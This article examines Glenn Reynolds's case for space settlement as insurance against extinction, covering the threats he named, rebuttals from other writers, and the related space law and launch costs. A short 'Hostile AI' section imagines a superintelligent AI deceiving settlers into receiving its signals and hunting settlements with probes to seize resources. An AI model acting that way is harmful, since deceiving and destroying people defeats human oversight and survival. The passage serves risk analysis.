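# Glenn Reynolds on Space Settlement as Insurance Against Human Extinction

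## Reynolds's argument and where he made it

Glenn Harlan Reynolds is a law professor at the University of Tennessee who specializes in space law and founded the political weblog Instapundit. He has argued that people should settle the Moon, Mars and other places beyond Earth so that no single disaster, natural or technological, can kill everyone. Scientists and science-fiction writers had made similar arguments for decades. Reynolds's version, in a short column from the early 2000s, has an unusually near deadline because he expected the danger within this century, mainly from weapons that were growing cheaper and easier to obtain.

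### A career in space law

Reynolds told HobbySpace, a website for space enthusiasts, that his earliest memories include watching launches from Mercury and Gemini, the first American crewed spaceflight programmes. He studied law at Yale, where Myres McDougal, Harold Lasswell and others had done early work on space law in the 1960s, so the subject seemed less far-fetched there than it might have elsewhere, though classmates still made Star Trek jokes. He later co-wrote the textbook *Outer Space: Problems of Law and Policy*, whose second edition appeared in 1997. In 2006 he was teaching a space law course that had more applicants than places.

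Reynolds also drafted a position paper on space for Al Gore's 1988 presidential campaign, according to KSL's *'Army of Davids'*, a reprint of a New York Post review. He sat on a White House advisory panel on space policy and held office in the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for space settlement. HobbySpace gives his post in the society as executive chairman, while The Space Review's *America's New Destiny in Space* (2021) gives it as executive vice president.

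Reynolds wrote about space for both lawyers and general readers. He responded to the Bush administration's space initiative in a law journal with *Space Law in the 21st Century* (Reynolds, 2004). After a dead Russian satellite hit an Iridium communications satellite, he explained the law of such collisions in a Popular Mechanics column, which Opinio Juris recommended to international lawyers in *Glenn Reynolds Explains Satellite Collisions under International Space Law* (2009). Under a 1972 convention, liability for a crash between spacecraft depends on fault, while liability for damage on the ground is absolute. Space Law Probe (2005), a space law weblog, described him as "all for sending humans to the moon and Mars" and linked to several of his pieces in favour of settlements.

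### What settlement is meant to insure against

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Reynolds was concerned mainly with extinction. According to *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, the usual reason for ranking extinction above every other disaster is that it prevents all future generations from existing as well as killing everyone alive at the time.

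A space settlement is a permanent community living beyond Earth. The International Space Station does not qualify because its crew rotates home, and a Moon base run the same way would not qualify either. A permanent community that needed regular deliveries from Earth would be poor insurance, since it would die out soon after the people on Earth did. The survival argument therefore requires a self-sufficient settlement, one that could survive and grow if all supplies from Earth stopped. The Space Review, an online magazine on space policy, contrasts this with the small outposts that governments are likely to build in the next half-century, each tied to Earth by a "fragile umbilical cord". It considers self-sufficiency by far the harder task.

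Dispersal means spreading people over many places so that one disaster cannot reach them all. It does not make a disaster on Earth less likely. Practical Ethics treats this as a limitation, because work aimed at one known risk, such as nuclear war, may do more against that risk than a distant refuge would. But a refuge can help against dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Eggs in one basket

Advocates of dispersal usually explain it with the proverb about eggs and baskets, which entered the debate through science fiction. Arthur C. Clarke was using it in the 1950s. According to a leader in The Economist that Practical Ethics quotes and disputes, he told readers that on Earth alone "humanity had too many eggs in one rather fragile basket." Reynolds credited another novelist, Robert Heinlein, with saying that the Earth was too fragile a basket to hold all of our eggs. Neither The Economist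 nor Reynolds names the book or speech, so it is hard to tell which novelist used the phrase first. Potomac Institute's *Global Extinction or a Space Industrial Complex* reproduces a passage in which the British physicist Stephen Hawking told the website Big Think that humanity ought not to keep all its eggs in one basket, "or on one planet".

Reynolds called this idea diversification, as investors do. Diversification works for investors only when their holdings do not all fail together, and the same condition applies to planets.

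### The column answering Hawking

An interview Hawking gave in October 2001 prompted the column. In the Daily Telegraph article *Colonies in space may be only hope, says Hawking*, Highfield (2001) reported his warning that a doomsday virus was likely to wipe out the human race before the end of the millennium unless people set up colonies in space. Letters containing anthrax had just reached Washington and three American states, and Reuters reported them alongside the warning in a dispatch that Molloy (2001) forwarded to a mailing list in *Humans doomed without space colonies, says Hawking*. In that dispatch, Hawking made the broader point that too many accidents can befall life on a single planet, so he did not think humanity would survive the next thousand years "unless we spread into space". An expert on doomsday scenarios promptly called the prediction "fatalistic and highly unlikely"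 in a Space.com report, which Molloy (2001) also forwarded.

Reynolds disagreed with Hawking from the opposite direction. "I think that Hawking is an optimist," he wrote.

Reynolds probably wrote the column. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, hosts a copy with no byline or date, under the file name "glenn". The writer wants government to promote space tourism and pay for research into cheaper engines, and Reynolds recommended both to HobbySpace a few years later. The column likely dates from between October 2001 and the start of 2003, because the writer mentions the attacks of September 2001 and Hawking's remark, and describes the space shuttle as flying routinely without mentioning the loss of Columbia in February 2003. The best guess for the original publisher is Tech Central Station, an online magazine for which Reynolds often wrote about space, though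 he also covered the subject for Fox News.

He began by playing down the weapons then in the news. He thought fears of a biological attack in the next five or ten years were probably exaggerated. Anthrax was frightening but could not kill enough people to cripple a society. Smallpox was hard to obtain and easy to vaccinate against, and the populations whose members were most likely to use it were also the most vulnerable if it spread out of control.

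Reynolds wrote that this reassurance was temporary, because far more dangerous agents were coming and the technology for making them was becoming steadily cheaper and more available. He granted that its spread would also make defences and antidotes easier to devise. But he still thought disaster might have the advantage over the long term, because a biological agent "only has to get away once", however many others people had contained before it.

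Reynolds did not state the arithmetic behind his argument. If each dangerous agent independently has a probability *p* of escaping control, the probability that at least one of *n* agents escapes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one per cent, the probability for a hundred agents is about 63 per cent. Defences can keep up only if they reduce *p* fast enough to offset the growing number of agents and of people able to make them. Reynolds gave no figures for either trend and wrote only that disaster "may" have the advantage, which is about as strong a claim as his reasoning supports.

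Reynolds disagreed with Hawking's thousand-year timescale only because he placed the contest in "the next century, not the next millennium". He wrote that prevention and defence made sense in the short term but had limits. Colonies on the Moon, on Mars, in orbit and perhaps on asteroids would put humanity beyond the reach of "just about any single catastrophe". The one exception he named was an explosion of the Sun, and he added that stars of its type seldom explode. The rest of the column is about policy, mainly how to make reaching space cheaper. It ends by comparing humanity to a chick that has outgrown its egg and must emerge or die.

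Two parts of this reasoning are weaker than the rest. One is the step from devastation to extinction. Reynolds wrote that an escaped agent could "devastate humanity", and elsewhere in the column he imagined Luddites who want to smash civilisation back to the Neolithic. Both disasters leave survivors, so neither is the extinction that settlements are supposed to insure against. Settlements might still be useful after such a disaster because, as Practical Ethics points out, they could send relief to a ruined Earth, but that is a more modest benefit than saving the species.

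The other is timing, because Reynolds dated the dangers but not the settlements. He called for research into fully closed life support and into resources that colonists could find where they landed, which suggests that he had self-sufficient communities in mind. Hawking later said that people would not establish self-sustaining colonies for at least a hundred years. If he was right about that and Reynolds was right about the weapons, the danger will come before colonies can survive on their own. Hawking's destination was also much farther away. Centauri Dreams' *Hawking* (2006) reports that he told the BBC that year that nowhere else in the solar system is like the Earth and that people would have to go to another star. Reynolds was content with places that spacecraft had already reached, and his deadline of a century hardly allowed for anywhere farther.

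### The threats and their dates

Reynolds named four threats, roughly in order of urgency.

| Threat | Why Reynolds thought it dangerous | When |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The technology is becoming cheaper and more available, and one escape is enough | Exaggerated for five or ten years; disaster may outpace prevention over the next century |
| Nuclear weapons modified for fallout | A surprisingly small number could spread lethal fallout around the globe | Not yet serious; serious "within a couple of decades" |
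| Nanotechnology | He described no mechanism | A lesser threat than biological weapons for some time; a danger within this century |
| An asteroid steered into Earth | Perhaps ten times as difficult as a mission to meet an asteroid | "Not too distant future", among the "farther-out" scenarios |

Reynolds presumably used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that would build objects atom by atom. Many people feared it in the early 2000s because some of the machines might copy themselves. His date for fallout weapons, a couple of decades after the column, is the most exact of the four and passed in the early 2020s.

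Reynolds's asteroid scenario relies on an overstated claim about private spaceflight. He wrote that private companies were "already launching" missions to asteroids, and that diverting one was a modest further step, within reach of small nations, terrorist groups or Luddites. Yet when HobbySpace interviewed him in or after 2006, the interviewer could cite only a company with an asteroid probe "on its drawing board". Steering a large asteroid may also be more than ten times harder than meeting one, and Reynolds offered no calculation of the difference.

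All four threats, including the asteroid, would be caused by people. Practical Ethics lends some support to that emphasis. It estimates the natural risk of extinction at not much more than one in a million per year, reasoning that an average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humans are more numerous, widespread and adaptable than most. It considers the human-made threats far more probable, though some of them might not cause extinction, and adds that people create new dangers much faster than nature does.

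Reynolds also wrote about natural threats, including a March 2004 column on asteroid strikes for Tech Central Station. In *Armageddon Now!*, a brief notice for the magazine Reason, Doherty (2004) asked whether a giant asteroid might destroy civilisation and perhaps human life itself, and gave Reynolds's answer as "Yes, it might." Doherty did not mention a remedy, so the notice is evidence that Reynolds took the danger seriously, but not that he prescribed settlement for it.

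### *An Army of Davids* and the other reasons for going

Reynolds (2006) discussed space in a much more optimistic context in *An Army of Davids*, a book whose theme is that cheap technology gives individuals powers that once belonged to large companies and governments. Chapter 11 is titled "Space: It's Not Just for Governments Anymore." The next chapter covers the Singularity, a predicted point at which technological change, driven largely by machine intelligence, becomes too fast to forecast.

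Readers at the time described the chapter as being about who should run spaceflight. HobbySpace's interviewer thought it was about how private and commercial efforts were changing space exploration, and noted a proposal to revive the President's Space Council to look into high costs and the concentration of the aerospace industry. Farrell Media's *An Army of…Venus explorers!* highlighted Reynolds's explanation of why Apollo's momentum had died, in which NASA's bureaucratic inertia and bookkeeping were prominent. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2006) singled out six pages on Project Orion, an old design for a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. None of these readers mentions extinction, but a reviewer could easily pass over a paragraph on survival, so it is unclear whether Reynolds repeated the column's argument in the chapter.

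The book and the column share the premise that technology puts into a few hands what once took a large organisation. Fourmilab's reviewer noted that this empowerment is morally neutral and lets bad people "wreak more havoc", but sided with Reynolds's optimism because good people greatly outnumber bad ones and can act as a kind of immune system. Outnumbering bad people is a good defence against most crimes, but a much poorer one against a weapon that has to escape only once, the danger Reynolds had described in the column. Foresight's *New Reynolds' book covers nanotech & power* quotes his suggestion that nanotechnology might prove the "ultimate empowerer" of ordinary people, though the column listed it among the things that might kill them. Reynolds was a director of Foresight, which promotes nanotechnology.

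Elsewhere Reynolds gave reasons for going into space that would hold even if Earth were safe. In his Fox News column *The Case for Space Cowboys*, he asked whether the model for space should be Antarctica or the Wild West, and chose the West. He was answering a "Sir Martin", presumably the British astronomer Martin Rees. He said the American frontier was open to new projects, made many people rich and loosened the hold of bureaucrats and "professional tastemakers" on society.

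Money is more prominent in his later work. In *America's New Destiny in Space*, Reynolds (2020) divided the history of spaceflight into a visionary phase, a government-funded command-economy phase, and a "sustainable" phase now beginning, in which space activity earns enough to fund its own growth. The Space Review's reviewer lists the prospects he described, including solar power from orbit, asteroid mining and helium-3 from the Moon, and complains that he relied on Frederick Jackson Turner's thesis about the American frontier, which historians have largely abandoned. In a podcast with the Pacific Research Institute, a think tank, he discussed what space could do for energy supply, the climate and innovation.

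## Which catastrophes settlements could survive

A short formula shows how much protection dispersal gives. A shared catastrophe is a disaster that would strike Earth and the settlements together. Let *c* be the probability of one over some period, say a century. Let *q* be the probability that any one self-sufficient place, Earth included, fails for reasons of its own in that period. If those separate failures are independent, the probability that all *n* places fail is

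*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*n*

The first term covers a shared catastrophe, and the second covers the case in which there is no such catastrophe but every place fails separately. The 10 per cent value for *q* in the table is only illustrative.

| Self-sufficient places | Extinction risk if *c* = 0 | Extinction risk if *c* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Earth alone) | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 5.1% |
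| 10 | one in ten billion | about 5% |

Two settlements would cut the risk of extinction a hundredfold if there were no shared catastrophes, but only by roughly two-thirds if the shared risk were 5 per cent. Further settlements would then barely help, and lowering the shared risk by a tenth of a percentage point would do slightly more good than adding any number of them.

The philosopher Toby Ord made this point without the algebra in *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, where he said that dispersal works only against independent risks. In a passage that Rendall (2024) quotes in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Ord wrote that disease, war and tyranny are correlated between planets, so trouble on one makes trouble on the others somewhat more likely. He thought a few risks were almost completely correlated, including hostile AI and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change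 in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Settlements still give some protection against disease, war and tyranny because those risks are only partly correlated.

A shared risk also recurs. If it is 5 per cent a century, humanity has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty, however many planets it occupies. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settling space would lower extinction risk enough to give humanity a very long future. In the discussion of his post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a reader objected that the risk falls exponentially if parts of humanity survive or fail independently. Thorstad answered that the risk would have to keep falling fast, and that somebody needs to explain why it would. The reader had already granted the main exception, that a larger population would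 be in more danger if a single person anywhere could destroy everything.

Most writers in this debate respond to the general argument for settlement rather than to Reynolds by name, but their points are still relevant to the threats he listed.

### Shelters on Earth

The places in the formula need not be on different planets. A sealed shelter in a desert counts as one of the *n* if the people inside can outlast whatever kills everyone outside. In an article excerpted on Andrew Sullivan's blog as *Delaying The Inevitable*, Anders Sandberg, Jason Matheny and Milan Ćirković wrote that colonising space might be the most effective protection against extinction, but refuges on Earth would probably be cheaper.

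Nick D and Rob S (2019) estimated the difference in cost in *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, written for a contest in which two people who disagree have to reach a joint conclusion. For Mars, they took Elon Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a self-sustaining city of a million and scaled it down to 16,000 people, which gives $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. For Earth, they used the cost of an enormous office building that could house the same number, about $1 billion, and left out the extra cost of food and power. The Martian figure is probably too low, because a town of 16,000 is unlikely to support itself as cheaply per person as a city of a million.

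They also looked at Biosphere 2, the sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. Over sixteen months the oxygen fell from 20.9 to 14.5 per cent because bacteria in the overly rich soil were consuming it. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple arithmetic until staff outside pumped in more oxygen. Settlers on Mars would have to supply their own oxygen, although they could ask for advice by radio.

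The advocate for space conceded that shelters should come first. The advocate for shelters had noted that a government can close a shelter when money or interest runs out, whereas bringing thousands of colonists home would cost billions of dollars over several years. In the discussion of *Security Among The Stars*, Lankhof's appraisal of settlement and extinction risk, Lankhof agreed that good shelters might offer similar benefits but knew of none designed specifically to save humanity, while several groups were trying to settle space.

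### Asteroids

Dispersal protects humanity most easily against natural impacts. The fires and darkened skies that follow an impact stay on the planet that was hit, and killing everyone would take a separate impact for each settlement.

The risk of an extinction-level impact is already small, however. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, gives the traditional estimate as about one in a hundred million per year. Astronomers have found most of the dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres across to change its course.

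Shelters on Earth might work as well as settlements. The philosopher Ian Stoner, arguing against a colony on Mars, joked that the dinosaurs died for lack of blankets, not a space programme. Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, answers that the real alternative to Mars is a huge series of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years, which makes the choice harder. Nick D and Rob S also accept that after a large enough impact, a shelter would need to be about as capable as a colony. But deflecting an asteroid would save Earth's population, which neither a bunker nor a colony can do.

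### Engineered disease

Reynolds put biological weapons first, and distance is an obstacle to them. Only an infected traveller or contaminated cargo could carry a pathogen between worlds. The voyage to Mars takes about six months or more, long enough for symptoms of most diseases to appear before the ship arrives. The Moon is only days away, so settlers there would have to quarantine arrivals.

Neither barrier is complete. A weapon's designer could choose a long incubation period, and an attacker could take the agent to every settlement. Someone might also transmit the recipe by radio, but Rendall points out that somebody at the other end would have to be willing to receive it.

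A shelter on Earth could keep out the same disease for much less money. After the epidemic ended, its residents could go outside and recover machinery, food and water. But they might break isolation before then. A commenter on Lankhof's essay imagines one sleepy resident ordering a pizza and exposing the whole shelter. On Mars, the surroundings would keep settlers isolated. Of the threats Reynolds named, disease best supports his argument, because he thought it the most urgent and because the cheaper alternative has a plausible weakness.

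### Nuclear war

Stoner also argued that people would carry war with them to Mars. Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war could happen there, but one on Earth would not necessarily spread to Mars. For it to spread, someone would need missiles that could reach the settlers and a reason to fire them. Existing missiles cannot travel that far, and a small colony would be a low-priority target.

The effects of nuclear war most likely to kill everyone on Earth, a nuclear winter or the worldwide fallout that Reynolds feared, depend on the atmosphere and would stay within it. In *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, an essay for the National Space Society's journal, Skran (2024) adds that nuclear weapons are less deadly in space. A vacuum carries no blast wave, no wind spreads the fallout, and settlers would already live behind heavy shielding against natural radiation.

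Shelters would do nearly as well as colonies in a nuclear war. Their residents could wait out fallout and a failed harvest or two, and planners could put them far from likely targets, though none would survive a direct hit. A colony's advantage is greatest if it stays out of the war. The other side would be more likely to attack a colony that belonged to a combatant or kept weapons.

### Self-copying machines

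In the worst case for molecular nanotechnology, known as grey goo, machines turn everything they touch into more of themselves. At least one working machine would have to reach a settlement, either by accident aboard a ship or because somebody sent it. Machines that only consumed their surroundings could not launch themselves, so distance would help keep them from spreading to settlements. But quarantine would have to be perfect, since a single copy would be enough to start the process again. A reader of Rendall's essay raised a harder version, in which self-copying spacecraft mine one planet for materials and then move on to the next, so distance would only delay them.

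Nick D and Rob S name grey goo as one of only two disasters that a colony could survive and a shelter could not. The self-replicating machines would probably consume a shelter's walls, whatever they were made of.

Space might also change how people develop the technology. Roy (2020), reviewing the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* for Centauri Dreams, suggests that researchers could do dangerous work in isolated facilities that others could destroy if something escaped. Deudney fears that remote settlers would instead drop whatever restraints people on Earth had agreed on. Skran replies that settlers do not want to become grey goo any more than anyone else does. That is a good reason to expect most of them to be careful, but one group could still be reckless.

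### Hostile AI

Reynolds's column did not list AI. AI is the second disaster for which Nick D and Rob S prefer a colony to a shelter, but they do not explain how the colony would keep an AI out. Ord thought the risk was almost completely correlated between planets, and Lankhof counts rogue AI among the hazards that spreading to other planets would not reduce.

Their reason is that nothing physical has to cross space. Software can travel by radio, and so can messages that might persuade settlers to run it. A radio signal reaches Mars in minutes and the outer planets in hours.

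Rendall replies that a transmission can only do harm if someone receives it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. He grants that some settlers would get around the controls, since even totalitarian states could not stop people from listening to foreign broadcasts, and that a superintelligent AI might be very good at tricking settlers into tuning in. But only a minority of settlements would have to resist. With ten in the solar system, he thinks there is a reasonable chance that some would.

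Commenters answered that the AI could send an automated probe to the settlements. A probe is much easier to send than a colony, a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and settlements would be more fragile than anything on Earth. Rendall thought it unlikely that an AI would bother to hunt down isolated settlers, and expected defenders who saw a probe coming to have the advantage. One commenter replied that an AI which destroyed humanity to turn all available resources into computing power would want Pluto too.

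Isolation might save settlers from an AI that kills only the people in its way, but probably not from one that tries to take everything. People in a shelter on Earth would be worse off in either case, because the AI's machines would already be nearby. But a settlement that refuses all contact cannot import spare parts.

Timing weakens the case further. Skran expects the first truly independent settlement to take at least several centuries, by which time people will almost certainly have learned to limit AI or succumbed to it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a broader critique of Thorstad, likewise treats superintelligence as a one-time danger rather than one that returns every century. If Skran's dates are right, settlements will come too late to serve as a refuge from it.

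### Dependence on Earth

A settlement that needs supplies from Earth adds nothing to *n*. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith make this objection in *A City on Mars* (2023). They reject the idea that space can save humanity from a disaster in the near term, and in a line Skran quotes, they write that the present age is "not golden enough" to produce an independent Martian economy.

Skran largely accepts their timescale. He thinks construction of an independent settlement may not begin for a hundred years, and that a self-supporting civilisation in space will take centuries. But he replies that nobody knows how much time is available, because war, disease or a loss of interest in large projects could end humanity's chance to settle space at any point. If the time is very short, people will die out whatever they do, and if it is very long, they can settle space slowly. In the cases between, they will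 survive only if they hurry, so he concludes that hurrying is never the worse choice.

That reasoning fails if early settlement brings the danger closer, and it leaves out how the same money might reduce the dangers directly. Skran's dates also make Reynolds's timing problem worse than Hawking's did, because Skran expects the odds of survival to improve materially only once settlements can support themselves, hundreds of years from now.

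Part of the argument might still hold if a colony didn't have to be fully self-sufficient. A commenter on Lankhof's essay calls self-sufficiency a spectrum and says a colony could repopulate the Earth if it could outlast a pandemic and then manage a couple of trips home. The commenter thinks this plausible by 2050 to 2060, a far more optimistic view than Skran's. Such a colony would help only in disasters that left Earth habitable and ended before the colony's supplies ran out.

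Settlers' biological needs may keep them dependent on Earth longer than their need for machinery. Roy expects them to keep importing plants, animals and microbes to renew their living systems. Gottlieb pointed out in 2019 that nobody knew whether people could reproduce reliably in low gravity, and suggested rotating stations orbiting Mars as a remedy.

### Dangers that settlement might create

Deudney and Émile Torres argue that space settlement would raise the probability of a shared catastrophe, which has so far been assumed to stay fixed.

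Deudney's main example is the asteroid. In The Space Review's *The dawn of the age of DART*, he argues that the technique for pushing an asteroid away from Earth is basically the same as the technique for steering one towards it. He roughly estimates that the asteroids and comets that could cross Earth's path have ten million to a hundred million times the destructive power of all nuclear weapons. Because a state on Earth would be committing suicide by using an asteroid as a weapon, while a state on Mars would not, he finds such attacks most plausible once colonies exist. He expects independent colonies to quarrel over resources and, as their inhabitants evolve into separate species, to fight one another.

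In the column hosted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Reynolds feared that terrorists might divert an asteroid and saw this as a reason to leave Earth. Deudney considers the technology for diverting asteroids a reason not to colonise space.

In *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (2024), Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, doubts both scenarios. An attacker has to hit a small target, while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss and would usually have months or longer to respond. Anyone able to steer a large asteroid could build simpler weapons of mass destruction first, and contagious biological weapons would be much cheaper. This is a strong answer to Reynolds's terrorist scenario but a weaker one to Deudney's, because Founders Pledge grants that Martians would have better access to asteroids and that some settlements might find the weapon more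 attractive than any state on Earth does.

Torres's argument concerns war more generally. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains that Torres rejects Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome for humanity. Torres prefers "maximin", which is to choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad, and thinks the worst outcome of colonisation is catastrophic war between civilisations. But staying on Earth could end in extinction, so maximin favours staying only if such a war would be worse than extinction. Torres can argue that it would be, because the argument is about endless suffering as well as death.

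In his 2019 reply, Ćirković argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage over any fleet that had to cross interstellar space, and that plunder makes no sense when billions of other stars are undefended. He accuses Torres of conflating the settlement of the solar system, the galaxy and other galaxies, and says there is no support for the idea that a colony on Mars would lead to new species and deadly conflict.

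His argument from distance applies more strongly to remote colonies than to near ones, and Reynolds wanted colonies on the Moon and Mars. Deudney warns, in a passage Rendall quotes, that giant lasers might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as a ballistic missile crosses the Earth. Skran answers that beams spread out over such distances and that missiles would take months to arrive. But he concedes that an attacker could destroy a couple of settlements. He is confident because he expects there to be thousands eventually, so the first few would have little of that protection.

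Ćirković returned to the debate in *We the Living* (2026) to answer a different complaint. The anthropologist John Traphagan had asked which humanity space colonisation would save, and James Johnson-Schwartz and colleagues had pointed out that the direct beneficiaries would be the settlers and their descendants, since everyone on Earth would be dead. Ćirković replies that extinction would destroy all of humanity, so there are not several humanities to choose between, and that the natural first question about a lifeboat is whether it works.

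## The law and launch costs of settlement

Reynolds thought the main obstacle to settling space was the price of getting there. In the column that the Lifeboat Foundation hosts, he made lower costs the first goal of any serious settlement policy and complained that spaceflight was in many ways more expensive than it had been in the 1960s. He blamed government, arguing that public programmes tend to grow more expensive over time and that nothing had pushed prices down because governments had so far run all human spaceflight.

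### Tourists, prizes and engines

Reynolds thought paying customers would bring launch costs down, and that tourism was the industry most likely to do so soon. Dennis Tito, an American businessman, had bought a trip to the International Space Station in 2001. Reynolds wanted government to encourage space tourism with lighter regulation and protection from lawsuits.

Reynolds wanted public money to go instead to research, including work on cheaper and more reliable engines and on laser launch, in which a beam from the ground supplies a rocket's energy. Companies would get the results as quickly as possible. For the longer term, he wanted work on closed life support, which recycles a crew's air, water and waste, and surveys of the Moon, Mars and asteroids for materials that colonists would need. He said the space station was no use for testing life support. He called NASA a "trucking-and-hotel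 company" because the shuttle existed mostly to take people to a station where they spent most of their time on maintenance.

In his later interview with HobbySpace, he added prizes, such as the X Prize for private crewed spaceflight and NASA's small Centennial Challenges. He had also become less worried about lawsuits. Injured tourists or their families might sue, he said, but they would probably lose, as plaintiffs do in other extreme sports. He approved of the American rules for private spaceflight, which protect bystanders and let informed passengers accept the risk, because the only sure way to protect passengers at that stage was to ground the vehicle.

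The interviewer hoped that the space industry would grow as the personal computer industry had, with enthusiasts starting small companies. Reynolds hoped so too, but he pointed out that a launch company needs far more capital than a computer firm because it has to be big enough to build and fly several rockets.

Congress had already adopted Reynolds's goal in a 1988 law, which he called the Space Settlements Act. It committed the United States to extending human life beyond the atmosphere, "leading ultimately to the establishment of space settlements", and required NASA to report periodically on its progress. Presidents Reagan and Bush endorsed the policy, and according to Reynolds the Clinton administration neither renounced nor emphasised it. He complained that NASA had "dropped the ball" and that little had come of the law. Setting a goal and requiring reports were always unlikely to achieve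 much by themselves, and NASA already had to pay for a shuttle and a station.

### Article II and the settlers' land

Investors may also want to know who will own what they build. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating territory in space "by claim of sovereignty", use, occupation or any other means. In *The New Frontier*, an article for National Review Online, Reynolds and David Kopel, a columnist for the site, argued that this provision should be dropped (Kopel and Reynolds, 2002). They wanted to keep other parts of the treaty, including its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

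Kopel and Reynolds maintained that the State Department had backed Article II mainly to take money away from NASA. They relied on two government documents that Alan Wasser of the National Space Society had obtained and the engineer Robert Zubrin had reprinted in a book. In one, Henry Owen, an assistant secretary of state, gave two reasons for accepting the article. It would support a more cooperative policy towards the Soviet Union and, "more importantly", it would save money for foreign aid and domestic purposes. Kopel and Reynolds concluded that easing tension was "merely a pretext". Owen did care more about the money, but he gave the Soviet reason as a real one, and he had no obvious need to deceive the colleague he was writing to.

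They offered President George W. Bush two options. The United States could withdraw from the treaty, which any state may do on a year's notice, and announce that it would still follow the provisions it liked. Or it could stay in and start a programme to lay the foundations for settlement, without treating Article II as an obstacle. They thought the second option might cause trouble in the long run.

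They also argued that private citizens could own land in space even under the treaty. They wrote that, by wide agreement among scholars of space law, the treaty forbids only national sovereignty. They relied on John Locke's theory that people acquire land by working it, and held that Americans who settled Mars would own the land they cultivated. The U.S. government could defend that property without claiming any Martian territory, much as it protects its citizens on the high seas.

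Whether the Outer Space Treaty permits private ownership of land in space is more disputed than Kopel and Reynolds acknowledged. Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies and citizens do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Lawyers who read the treaty strictly conclude that a government cannot grant or enforce title to land that it may not claim itself. Kopel and Reynolds unintentionally supported this reading when they predicted that China would mine and control the Moon through "ostensibly private" corporations. The treaty would do little to stop that if private ownership falls outside Article II.

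Their larger concern was who would govern the settlers. They argued that colonists who declared independence would not be bound by a treaty among Earth's governments, but that the United States could not admit a Martian "New California" as its fifty-first state. Because Article II forbids only *national* appropriation, they feared that the United Nations might claim authority over Mars. They wanted the American Constitution to protect settlers. They do not mention extinction in the article, although Reynolds wrote it at about the same time as the column on Hawking.

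### Rights to resources without sovereignty

By 2006 Reynolds was proposing a milder legal change. He told HobbySpace that he saw no major legal barrier to building a commercial Moon base, extracting water from a lunar crater or prospecting for platinum, though he feared bureaucratic resistance. When asked whether a company should claim a whole asteroid or just take resources from it, as fishing fleets do at sea, he said he would welcome a statute modelled on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. That 1980 law lets Americans mine the ocean floor while disclaiming national sovereignty over it. A similar law for space would recognise citizens' rights without requiring the United States to leave the treaty.

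Congress passed a law very much like this in 2015. Under the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, an American who recovers resources from an asteroid or another body in space may own, transport, use and sell them, subject to the country's international obligations. Using words much like those of the seabed law, Congress added that it was not asserting sovereignty over any celestial body. Asteroid-mining companies had lobbied for the bill, so the resemblance is not evidence that Reynolds influenced it.

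Two measures in 2020 built on the statute. In an April executive order, President Trump rejected the idea that space is a global commons and told the State Department to seek foreign support for the American position on resources. In October, the United States and seven other countries signed the non-binding Artemis Accords. The signatories affirmed that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation, and agreed to create "safety zones" around their operations, where others are expected to coordinate with them to avoid harmful interference.

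None of these measures gives anyone title to land. A mining company can manage without it, since it sells what it digs up and moves on, but settlers need secure land more, for homes and farms. Under the treaty they keep ownership of whatever they build on another world, so an American on Mars could own a house but would have no recognised title to the land beneath it.

### *America's New Destiny in Space* and the prize problem

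Reynolds returned to costs in his 2020 book. In his history of spaceflight, the visionary phase ran from the writings of the Russian theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky to the rockets of the American Robert Goddard. The command-economy phase began when the German government started paying for rockets and ended with the last shuttle flight. The Space Review points out that the phases overlap, since communications satellites have covered their own costs for decades and governments still fund much of the activity in space.

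Reynolds recommended light regulation, prizes and a government that buys services from companies. The reviewer thought the record of prizes was poor. The organisers announced the original X Prize in 1996, but the first commercial customer did not fly until 2021, and he flew with Blue Origin, which had never competed for the prize. Only one team from the later Google Lunar X Prize had attempted a landing, and its lander crashed. SpaceX had instead succeeded by winning government awards.

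The criticism is a little harsh on the first prize, which a team won in 2004 by flying a crewed craft, as the prize intended. But the reviewer is right about SpaceX, whose success complicates Reynolds's claim that markets lower costs while governments raise them. Some of the awards were fixed-price deals, so the company had to cover any overruns, whereas older contracts reimbursed a contractor's costs and added a fee. Government money helped lower prices once the terms changed, which supports Reynolds's advice that government should act as a customer.

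Launch prices did fall, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to about $2,700 for the first Falcon 9 in 2010, according to NASA figures cited in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its sale of shares. Tourism had little to do with the drop. Connectivity, mostly the Starlink satellite internet service, brought in $11.4 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, and the company still describes space tourism as an emerging industry. Reynolds correctly expected commercial demand to matter, but he was wrong to expect it to come from tourists.

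Accounts of the book emphasise prosperity. Podbean's notice for a Reynolds interview mentions trillions of dollars in possible wealth and "incredible new energy" for civilisation. Neither the notice nor the review mentions extinction, so survival is probably not a main theme of such a short book, though Reynolds may touch on it.

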